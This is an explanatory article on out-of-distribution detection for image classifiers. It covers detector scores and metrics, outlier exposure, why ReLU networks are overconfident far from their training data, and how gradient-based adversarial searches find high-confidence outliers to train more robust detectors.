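# Using adversarial attacks to find high-confidence outliers and improve out-of-distribution detection

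## How a detector tells familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data used to train a machine-learning model. An image classifier trained to name traffic signs will name a sign for any picture, even one of a mailbox, because its possible answers don't include "none of these". An OOD detector is a second test, run alongside the classifier, that should flag the mailbox before anyone acts on the answer. A change to the picture too small for a person to notice can defeat this test by making the model highly confident that the mailbox is a stop sign. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used this weakness to find unfamiliar pictures that a model scores with high confidence, then trained the detector to reject them. Most of the experiments concern image classifiers.

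An input is familiar, or in-distribution, if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, such as another photograph of a stop sign taken on the same kind of road with the same kind of camera. Any other input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD). In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of OOD input: those that belong to none of the classes the model was trained to recognize, such as a mailbox, and those that belong to a known class but look different from the training data, such as a stop sign half covered in snow. Detection research mostly concerns the first kind.

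Researchers usually test a detector on unfamiliar images from another dataset. For example, they train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, then check whether the detector can tell new CIFAR-10 pictures from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The task is harder with CIFAR-100 in place of SVHN, because some of its hundred classes are closely related to the original ten. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) explains that much the same problem has other names, including novelty detection and open-set recognition, in communities that run their tests slightly differently.

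### From logits to a score

A classifier with K classes produces K real numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose a classifier has three classes (stop, yield and speed limit signs) and a photograph of a stop sign produces the logits 6, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5, so the probabilities are roughly 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. The largest of these, 0.976, is the model's confidence.

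A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will turn up, so engineers usually set the threshold on familiar data alone, at the value that lets through a chosen share of it, often 95%. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) still describes this approach as the dominant one, and detectors that use it differ in how they compute the score.

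The simplest score is the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score, called maximum softmax probability, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. An input counts as familiar when the classifier gives one class a much higher probability than the others. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against taking the score literally, because their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

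Softmax also throws something away. Let the mailbox produce the logits 2, −2 and −3, each exactly 4 lower than the stop sign's. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the mailbox too gets a confidence of 0.976, and no score computed from the probabilities alone can separate the two pictures. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the missing level, the energy:

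E(x) = −log(exp z₁ + exp z₂ + … + exp z_K),

where the z's are the logits. The stop sign's energy is −log 413.5, or −6.02, and the mailbox's is −2.02. Low energy marks an input as familiar, which in practice means that at least one known class received a large logit. The two scores are close relatives, because the logarithm of the confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit (−6.02 + 6 for the stop sign, −2.02 + 2 for the mailbox). Liu and colleagues give a real pair much like this invented one: a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

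Other detectors look further back in the network, at its features, the numbers in the layer just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the features of the training images class by class, which gives each class a centre μ_c, and estimated one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features spread around their centres. The score of a new input with features h is

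M(x) = max over classes c of −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre. Unlike an ordinary distance, this one takes account of how much variation is normal in each direction. If features typically stray by 3 units one way and by 1 unit another, a point 3 units out has a squared distance of 1 in the loose direction and 9 in the tight one. Familiar here means close to the cluster of some known class.

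A fourth score requires giving the classifier an extra output, number K + 1, for "unknown", and training it to use that output on a collection of unfamiliar examples. The score is the probability of that output, and a high value flags the input as unfamiliar. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this design. It also introduced the terms "outliers" for the unfamiliar examples used in training and "OOD" inputs for those met at test time. Outliers need not resemble OOD inputs, and the hope is usually that what the classifier learns from outliers will carry over to OOD inputs. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that when training succeeds perfectly, one minus the probability of the extra output is the chance that the input came from the familiar data and not from the outlier collection. Under this score, "familiar" therefore means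 "more like the training data than like these particular outliers", and a different outlier collection would change which inputs count as familiar.

Researchers disagree about whether any of these quantities measures unfamiliarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of them does. Even so, both attackers and defenders use them as scores.

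### Two ways to grade a detector

Two measures recur throughout this literature. Both can be computed from ten made-up confidences, five for familiar inputs and five for OOD inputs. In the last row, an attacker has raised two of the OOD confidences, from 0.70 to 0.98 and from 0.60 to 0.96.

| Confidences | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
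| OOD inputs | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| OOD inputs after the attack | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. With only five familiar inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold is 0.80. Before the attack, the detector accepts one of the five OOD inputs, which scores 0.85, so FPR95 is 20%. The attack doesn't change the familiar inputs, so the threshold stays the same, but the detector now accepts three of the five OOD inputs and FPR95 rises to 60%.

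AUROC is the probability that a random familiar input ranks as more familiar than a random OOD input, with half credit for a tie. Here there are 25 such pairs. Before the attack, only one pair is ranked wrongly (the familiar input scores 0.80 and the OOD input 0.85), so AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. After the attack, the OOD input at 0.98 outranks four familiar inputs, the one at 0.96 outranks three, and the one at 0.85 still outranks one. That makes eight wrong pairs, so AUROC falls to 17/25, or 0.68. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average. If the attacker had raised all five OOD inputs above 0.99, every pair would be wrong and AUROC would be 0. Real attacks commonly push AUROC far below 0.5.

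Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that rescaling the scores changes neither measure as long as their order stays the same, so we can compare a detector that uses energy with one that uses probabilities. Because only the order matters, the digit classifier could be very confident about noise and still be of some use. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 against that noise because real digits usually scored even higher.

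A detector can improve much more on FPR95 than on AUROC, or improve on one and get worse on the other. When Liu and colleagues replaced confidence with energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier, average FPR95 over six OOD test sets fell from 51% to 33%, while average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. AUROC fell on two of the six sets, from 0.885 to 0.852 for a set of textures and from 0.919 to 0.910 for the house numbers of SVHN, although FPR95 improved on both.

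*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reverses the convention used here and treats OOD inputs as the class to find. Its FPR95 is therefore the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the toy scores, that version gives 20% before the attack and 80% rather than 60% after it. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

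### Outlier exposure

That 2018 paper introduced the training method on which most later work builds. Outlier exposure keeps the classifier's K outputs and adds a penalty for confident predictions on outliers. The training process minimises

(average over familiar inputs of −log p_y(x)) + λ · (average over outliers of −(1/K) · Σₖ log pₖ(x′)).

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/K, and the model's prediction on an outlier x′. This penalty is smallest when the prediction is uniform. For the mailbox from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, the penalty is 3.02. A uniform prediction would lower it to log 3, about 1.10. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and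 1.0 for text, and chose these values so that classification accuracy barely fell.

The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from a huge web-scraped collection of small photographs, with every image that also appears in the CIFAR sets removed. Ten more epochs of training with these outliers raised average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978. Detection also improved on inputs quite different from the training outliers. A house-number classifier trained with only natural photographs as outliers got better at flagging emojis.

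According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, a model trained ideally with this method has a confidence of P·m + (1 − P)/K, where P is the probability that the input came from the familiar data, m is the largest class probability it would have in that case, and K is the number of classes. With three classes, an input that is probably an outlier (P = 0.1) but looks very much like a stop sign (m = 0.97) gets a confidence of about 0.40. A sign that is certainly familiar (P = 1) but too blurred to read (m = 0.40) gets about the same confidence, so a confidence threshold treats the two alike.

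Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared several of these methods on a classifier of apple-leaf diseases, with photographs of flowers as the hard OOD test. Plain confidence did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.415, as did energy without retraining, at 0.404. Outlier exposure with 1,600 outliers raised AUROC to 0.826, though FPR95 was still 85%. A variant by Liu and colleagues, which pushes the energy of familiar inputs below one margin and that of outliers above another, reached an AUROC of 0.952 and an FPR95 of 21%. These results come from one small dataset, but they suggest that a score that works well on CIFAR-10 may not work well on other data.

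### Attacking the classifier and attacking the detector

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly visible change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. The attacker must usually stay within a perturbation budget ε, the most that any one pixel value may change. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 1/255 is one step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that such images take little computation to make. Over a decade later, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still reports the problem.

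The classic attack starts from a familiar input and tries to change its label, for example from "stop sign" to "yield". An attack on the detector usually starts from an unfamiliar input and tries to get it accepted under any label. Suppose the classifier gives a picture of a mailbox probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. An attacker can easily make a different class come out on top at 0.37, but the detector still flags the picture because the highest probability is the same. To get the mailbox accepted, the attacker has to push one of the probabilities, no matter which, past the threshold. The search therefore follows the detector's score instead of the classification loss. An attack can also make the detector reject a genuine stop sign, so that a car fails to act on it, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*.

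Chen and colleagues' experiments show that attacks on the classifier have little in common with attacks on the detector. They first altered CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 1/255, to change the classifier's label. Nine detectors, set to thresholds that flag 5% of ordinary familiar images, flagged between 4% and 13% of the altered ones. Chen and colleagues consider this correct, because a cat image with invisible noise is still a familiar input and the error is the classifier's. When they used the same budget to attack the detector instead, altering both familiar and OOD images, the FPR95 of outlier exposure rose from 4.5% to 99.99%.

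A detector can look robust simply because nobody has attacked it. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) made this criticism of earlier defences tested only against attacks on the classifier.

An attacker may want an input to be both misclassified and undetected. *TriScore* (2026) presents a detector built partly on energy and tests it against such an attack, which has an adjustable weight on evading detection. At a weight of zero, the attack targets only the classifier. In that case, 16% of inputs to one network (Swin-T) were both misclassified and undetected, at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs. At a weight of 0.5, the figure was 99%. At a weight of 4, it fell to 22%, presumably because the attack emphasized evasion so heavily that it left the label unchanged.

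## Why networks are confident far from their training data

An attack on a detector can succeed only if the model is highly confident about some inputs that belong to none of its classes. Researchers have found such inputs easily. For one very common kind of network, such inputs provably exist if inputs can be arbitrarily large.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, set out to generate pictures that a network would classify with near certainty, and hoped that people would recognize them too. Instead, most of the pictures looked like static or abstract patterns, which they called fooling images.

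They tested the networks LeNet, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, and AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They searched for images with an evolutionary algorithm, which stores the image with the highest probability found so far for each class. At each step, the algorithm picks a stored image, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. If the new image gets a higher probability for any class than the image stored for that class, the new image replaces the stored one.

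The outcome depended on how the algorithm represented an image. One version stored every pixel as a separate number, so the search began with random noise and altered pixels individually. The other used a small formula to compute each pixel's colour from its position. A single change to the formula alters the whole picture, and the resulting images tend to be symmetrical or repetitive.

Both versions produced images that the digit network classified with 99.99% confidence, and the pixel version needed fewer than 50 generations to do this for every digit. On ImageNet, the pixel version's median confidence across the classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 of them. The formula version reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, about the same as the network's confidence on natural photographs. Nguyen and colleagues also tried following the gradient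 of a class's probability, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, and again got mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence.

Many of the patterns contained some feature typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Many also repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks had learned local features more than the overall structure of objects.

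To test whether a network could learn to reject these images, Nguyen and colleagues added them to the training data as an extra class, retrained the network and ran the search again. For digits, evolution still found images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds. For ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspected the results differed because formula-made patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognizable formula-made pictures, bred by users of a website, into the extra class. It had apparently learned to spot the style of picture, which would not protect it from a search that produces a different style.

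Goodfellow and colleagues showed that finding high-confidence errors doesn't require evolutionary search, at least for small images. They fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to a digit classifier. It gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of the samples, and its average confidence on those was 92.8%. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of its values fall outside the range from 0 to 1 that real pixels occupy. A linear classifier with no hidden layers made the same mistake on 59.8% of the samples, so depth was not the cause.

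Later models have the same weakness. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) attacked CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. A single image could score highly for many very different captions, even though it was unrecognizable or unrelated to them.

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. Each class's region includes everything on its side of the boundary, which may be far more space than its training examples occupy. A point in that region far from the boundary can get high confidence even if it is nowhere near a training example.

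### The theorem

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a precise version of this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The other layers only multiply by weights, add and shift.

For a given input, each ReLU is either on (it passes its number through) or off (it outputs zero). While this on-off pattern stays the same, the network reduces to one affine function, z = Vx + a, where z is the list of logits, V is a matrix with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. A different pattern gives a different V and a. Because there are finitely many patterns, the network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and is affine inside each, which makes it piecewise affine. Networks with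 convolutional layers, residual connections, and max or average pooling are also piecewise affine.

The theorem's only condition is that V has no two identical rows in any region. Multiplying every number in an input x by α gives the point αx. If the condition holds, then for almost every x there is a class k whose probability at αx approaches 1 as α grows.

In the proof, αx moves away from the origin along a ray as α grows. Every region is convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes these unbounded outer regions to the lack of training data farther out that would lead to more boundaries.

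In that last region, let v_l be the row of V for class l, and let k be the class for which v_l · x is largest. The gap between the logit of k and that of any other class l is

z_k − z_l = α (v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l).

The first part is positive and grows in proportion to α, while the second stays fixed. The probability of class k is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)), where the sum runs over the other classes. As the gaps grow, the sum approaches 0 and the probability approaches 1.

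The condition rules out ties. If two classes had identical rows, the gap between them would never grow, and they could share the probability no matter how far out the input was. Different rows can still tie when x is exactly perpendicular to their difference, but the set of such inputs has zero volume, which is why the result holds for "almost every" input. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak. The condition fails where the output is constant, for example in a region where every unit of some layer is off, but they find it hard to imagine a normally trained network in which all the outer regions are like that, and they know of no way to make training produce one.

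Suppose there are two classes, the constants cancel, and an input x already in its final region has a logit gap of 0.5. Its confidence is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62. Scaling x by 10 raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 0.993. Scaling it by 20 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995. The confidence rises even though scaling the input adds no evidence for the class.

The outcome is less certain for an energy-based detector, because energy depends on the level of the logits as well as the gaps between them. Far out along the ray, the energy is roughly −α times the largest v_l · x. If that product is positive, the energy falls without limit and the detector scores the input as increasingly in-distribution. If it is negative, the energy rises and the detector flags the input.

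### Why temperature scaling does not help

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax, usually to make a classifier's confidence match its accuracy. With T = 10, the logit gap of 5 at 10x shrinks to 0.5, and the confidence drops back to 0.62. But at 100x the original gap is 50, the scaled gap is 5, and the confidence is 0.993 again. A higher temperature only moves the overconfident zone further out. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) plots a two-class toy problem in which the temperature-scaled network is still overconfident far from the data.

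Combining several networks does not solve the problem either. *Know Your Limits* (2020) proves that several common uncertainty scores computed from groups of ReLU networks settle at fixed values far from the data instead of rising with distance.

To reduce this overconfidence, Kristiadi and colleagues replace the fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution over possible weights. For two classes, the confidence then depends on roughly the logit gap divided by its uncertainty. Far from the training data, both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio levels off and the confidence approaches a limit below 1. Replacing only the last layer's weights is enough to produce this limit.

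The theorem also does not cover networks with layer normalization, a standard component of transformers. Layer normalization rescales the numbers inside a layer separately for every input, so a tenfold larger input no longer produces tenfold larger logits. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that the logits then stay bounded. Batch normalization keeps logits bounded only for the training data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for infinitely wide trained networks and checked it on small ones fitted to simple curves. Outside the training range, the plain ReLU network continued in a straight line, while networks with even one layer normalization soon levelled off. Bounded logits can still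 produce high confidence, since with two classes a gap of 7 between the logits gives more than 99.9%.

### Radial basis function networks

A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from distances to the training points x₁, …, x_N:

z_k(x) = Σᵢ c_ki · exp(−γ ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where the c's are learned coefficients and γ sets how quickly a point's influence fades. Far from every training point, all the exponentials are close to zero, so all the logits are too, and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

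Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training point and A the largest total difference between the coefficients of two classes. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.64. Beyond that distance, the confidence cannot exceed 0.11 in any direction.

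An RBF network made no errors on the noise that fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' other digit classifiers. However, its average confidence on ordinary test digits was only 60.6%, because a unit that responds only near one point does not generalize to shifted or otherwise altered versions of the same digit. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep networks from such units, but every model that resisted attacks fitted even its training data poorly. Later designs, such as the one in *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), keep the ReLU network and add a component that makes confidence provably fall with distance from the training data.

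### What changes when the inputs are images

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. If they lie between 0 and 1, a ray from the origin leaves the set of valid images at a finite α. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any valid image gets high confidence.

To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues took images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest factor α, at least 1, that raised the confidence to 99.9% when the image was multiplied by it. They then projected the scaled images back into the box by setting every value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%. They tested ordinary ("plain") networks and networks trained with adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), which penalises confidence on noise images that an attack has altered. The factors are medians over 10,000 trials.

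| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor for 99.9% confidence, plain | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Factor for 99.9% confidence, ACET | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Still above 95% after projection, plain | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Still above 95% after projection, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

Projecting onto the box did almost nothing to prevent high confidence in the plain networks. Multiplying a noise image by 8.1 pushes about 88% of its values above 1, so the projected CIFAR-10 images are mostly at maximum brightness with scattered darker values. They are valid images that look nothing like a cat or a truck, yet the networks assigned nearly all of them a confidence above 95%.

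ACET didn't eliminate the effect, and by the theorem it couldn't, since these are still ReLU networks. On MNIST it made the required scaling factor extremely large. On CIFAR-100 the median factor was the same as for the plain network, but the share of overconfident valid images fell from 99.8% to zero. Training can evidently prevent overconfidence on this kind of image within the valid pixel range while leaving the network just as overconfident outside it. SVHN is the exception, with half of the projected images still above 95% confidence.

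Rashid and colleagues' results also suggest that behaviour far outside the box is a poor guide to behaviour on pictures. They tested CIFAR-10 detectors on random noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six ordinary OOD test sets, four of pictures and two of noise. These are some of their average FPR95 figures:

| Detector | Noise × 10,000 | Six ordinary test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, no outliers in training | 100% | 51.1% |
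| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
| Energy, trained with outliers | 100% | 15.6% |
| Extra output for "unknown" | 20% | 5.7% |
| Gaussian clusters fitted to the features | 0% | 38.0% |

Outlier exposure failed completely on the enlarged noise but did well on the ordinary sets. The distance-based detector, a relative of the Mahalanobis score, did the reverse. The 20% for the extra output is an average over five runs with an error bar of 20 points, which would result from one complete failure and four perfect runs. The theorem still applies to a network with the extra output, but one of the classes is now "unknown", and the detector works if that happens to be the class the network is confident in.

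Some inputs, such as time, are not limited to a fixed range. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) studies networks that predict a patient's future diagnosis from a brain scan and a date. It shows that a ReLU network becomes overconfident even if only the date moves further into the future. The predictions can reach their limiting values within a few years of the last observation, well within the range a doctor might ask about.

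For ordinary pictures, however, there is evidence that networks become less confident as inputs become less familiar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs and sketches. The predictions generally drifted towards a cautious constant, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data. In networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, they traced this to the later layers, whose weights respond mainly to the few directions in which the features of training images vary. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants determine the output.

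This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to inputs that grow without limit, whereas the pixel values of a sketch or a noisy photograph stay within the normal range. But it means that networks are not usually highly confident on unfamiliar pictures, and it helps explain why confidence alone can detect out-of-distribution inputs at all. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions to the drift, including adversarial inputs.

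## Searching for unfamiliar inputs that the model scores with high confidence

A collection of ordinary unfamiliar pictures usually contains few that a model scores with high confidence. A gradient search can produce many more.

### The procedure

The search needs a starting outlier x, a score S that is higher for inputs the detector treats as more familiar, a budget ε, a step size η and a number of steps. It then repeats four operations:

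1. Compute the gradient of S, which gives the rate at which the score rises as each pixel value increases.
2. Raise every pixel value with a positive gradient by η, and lower every one with a negative gradient by η.
3. Project the image back into the allowed region. Any pixel value more than ε from where it started returns to the edge of the budget, and any value below 0 or above 1 returns to the valid range.
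4. Score the new image and keep it if it is the best so far.

In symbols, each step is

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + η · sign ∇S(x_t)),

where the projection Π forces the i-th pixel value into the interval from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed for attacks on classifiers. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε and clips the result to the valid range:

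x′ = clip(x + ε · sign ∇S(x)).

Both methods use only the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each pixel value separately. If gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i, moving every value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign raises the score by about ε · Σ|gᵢ|. No other change within the budget raises the score more, as long as the score is close to linear over that distance.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, the model has two classes, and the logit of class 1 exceeds that of class 2 by 6(x₁ − x₂). The search starts at (0.52, 0.50) with ε = 0.3 and η = 0.1. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ both widen the gap between the logits, so every step moves in the same direction.

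| Step | Pixels | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.52, 0.50) | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 1 | (0.62, 0.40) | 1.32 | 0.79 |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.30) | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| 3 | (0.82, 0.20) | 3.72 | 0.98 |
| 4 | (0.92, 0.10), projected back to (0.82, 0.20) | 3.72 | 0.98 |

After the third step both pixels have moved by 0.3, so projection cancels any further movement. If the search had started at (0.50, 0.52), it would have moved the pixels in the opposite directions and made the model equally confident in class 2, which would work just as well for an attack on the detector.

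FGSM would have reached (0.82, 0.20) in one step, because the gap here is exactly linear. In a deep network, the gradient changes as ReLUs switch on and off, so one long step in the initial direction can overshoot. PGD takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The score can still fall from one step to the next, so the procedure stores the best image and returns that instead of the last one.

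Hein and colleagues used this search to train ACET. Half of their starting images were training images with the pixels shuffled, and half were uniform noise. They blurred both kinds, so that neighbouring pixels had similar values, and then stretched the contrast back to the full range. The search could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, in 40 steps of 0.0075, so a value reached the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. For testing they used 200 steps of the same size, so a value could reverse direction and still reach the limit. Ten steps from a random starting point, with a limit of 1/255, were enough for Chen and colleagues to defeat detectors without robust training.

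### Why random noise does much worse

Adding random noise to an outlier takes less computation than using gradients. It would work fairly well in the two-pixel example, where one in four random directions is the right one. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so a random direction is far less likely to be right.

Suppose the logit gap is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, every weight has size 0.05, and the gap starts at 0. The search can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. If it moves every value by that amount in the direction that raises the gap, the gap rises by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.031, or about 4.8, and the confidence goes from 0.50 to 0.99. If each value instead moves up or down by 0.031 at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical total then grows with the square root of 3,072, which is about 55, so the gap changes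 by about 55 × 0.05 × 0.031, or 0.09, roughly 1/55 of the change from the search. If that random change happens to raise the gap, the confidence reaches only 0.52.

Trying more random patterns hardly helps. Raising the gap by five times the typical amount gives a confidence of just 0.61, and only about one random pattern in 3.5 million raises it by more than that.

Equal weights are the extreme case. If the model relied on only 100 of the pixel values, the ratio would be 10. But the gradient's advantage grows with the number of inputs that matter, which is usually large in an image classifier.

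### Choosing the score

Amit, Levy and colleagues (2020) point out in *FOOD* that the same kind of step can move an input up or down any differentiable score that the network computes. The choice of score affects what the search finds.

**Confidence.** Hein and colleagues maximise the logarithm of the largest class probability. If m is the class with that probability, the gradient is

∇ log p_m = ∇z_m − Σₖ pₖ ∇zₖ,

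so the search raises the leading logit relative to a weighted average of all of them. Chen and colleagues instead minimise the entropy of the prediction, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability.

Chen and colleagues generate outliers for training by maximising a third quantity, the outlier-exposure penalty itself. This can favour a less confident prediction, because the penalty rises steeply when any class gets a probability near zero. With three classes, the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 have a penalty of 2.00, while 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 have a penalty of only 1.61, although their confidence is much higher.

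**Energy.** An unfamiliar input gets past an energy detector when its energy is low, so the score to maximise is −E. Its gradient is

−∇E = Σₖ pₖ ∇zₖ,

the same weighted average that the confidence gradient subtracts. The two searches can therefore pull in different directions. A change that raised all three of the mailbox's logits by 4 would give it the stop sign's energy but leave its confidence the same, so only an energy search would gain from it. In Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, the energy gradient has the opposite use: it steers an image generator away from the familiar data to produce outliers.

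**Mahalanobis distance.** The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance from the features h to the nearest class centre μ_c. Its gradient with respect to the features is −2Σ⁻¹(h − μ_c), which backpropagation converts into a gradient for the pixels. The search moves the features towards the centre, and the score rises fastest in the directions where familiar features vary least. In the earlier example, with typical spreads of 3 units and 1 unit, a small step inward from a point 3 units out in both directions reduces the squared distance nine times as fast in the direction with the smaller spread. Practical versions of this detector combine the distances from several layers in a logistic regression, and Chen and colleagues attack the probability it outputs.

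If the model has an extra output for "unknown", the search lowers that output's probability. To get a particular label, the attacker can add a second term that raises the probability of that class.

### Checking that the result is still an outlier

A high score on an altered picture is a mistake only if the picture is still unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues assume that a small enough change doesn't affect what a picture shows, so a mailbox remains a mailbox. This is hard to dispute for a budget of 1/255, but it needs checking at 0.3. A budget of 0.3 is enough to draw a clearly visible digit on a plain grey image with every value at 0.5, with strokes at 0.8 on a background of 0.2. Hein and colleagues looked at examples of their altered noise and found no structure resembling the training images.

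They also considered what happens if the source of outliers overlaps the familiar data. The search may then end at a genuine familiar image, and training would lower the model's confidence in a picture it should recognise. The chance of this is close to zero with random noise, but not with photographs from the web. Chen and colleagues, like Hendrycks and colleagues, removed only the photographs that appear in CIFAR itself, so other photographs of cats and trucks can remain. These are also the photographs most likely to score highly before any search begins, so picking outliers by confidence would make this mistake more common. Gao and colleagues warn of a similar risk with generated outliers, which may be indistinguishable from the familiar data if they are too close to it.

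*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) measured how recognisable such images are. Its search starts from a familiar image and moves it at least a set distance away, while gradient steps keep the model confident in the original label. At the largest distance for CIFAR-10, the typical change to a pixel value was about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the maximum change Hein and colleagues allowed. The attacked network still gave every image its original label, with a confidence of about 1.0, but a separately trained network with a different architecture did so for only 48.5% of the images. In a pilot, five people were also less accurate than the attacked network.

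Guessing among ten classes would give about 10% accuracy, so 48.5% suggests that many of these images kept some trace of their class. Random noise of the same total size cut the second network's accuracy further, to about 15%. A second network is an imperfect check, though, because the same change may fool both networks. On handwritten digits, two different networks agreed on the original label for at least 95% of the altered images, but this could mean either that the digits were still legible or that both networks made the same mistake.

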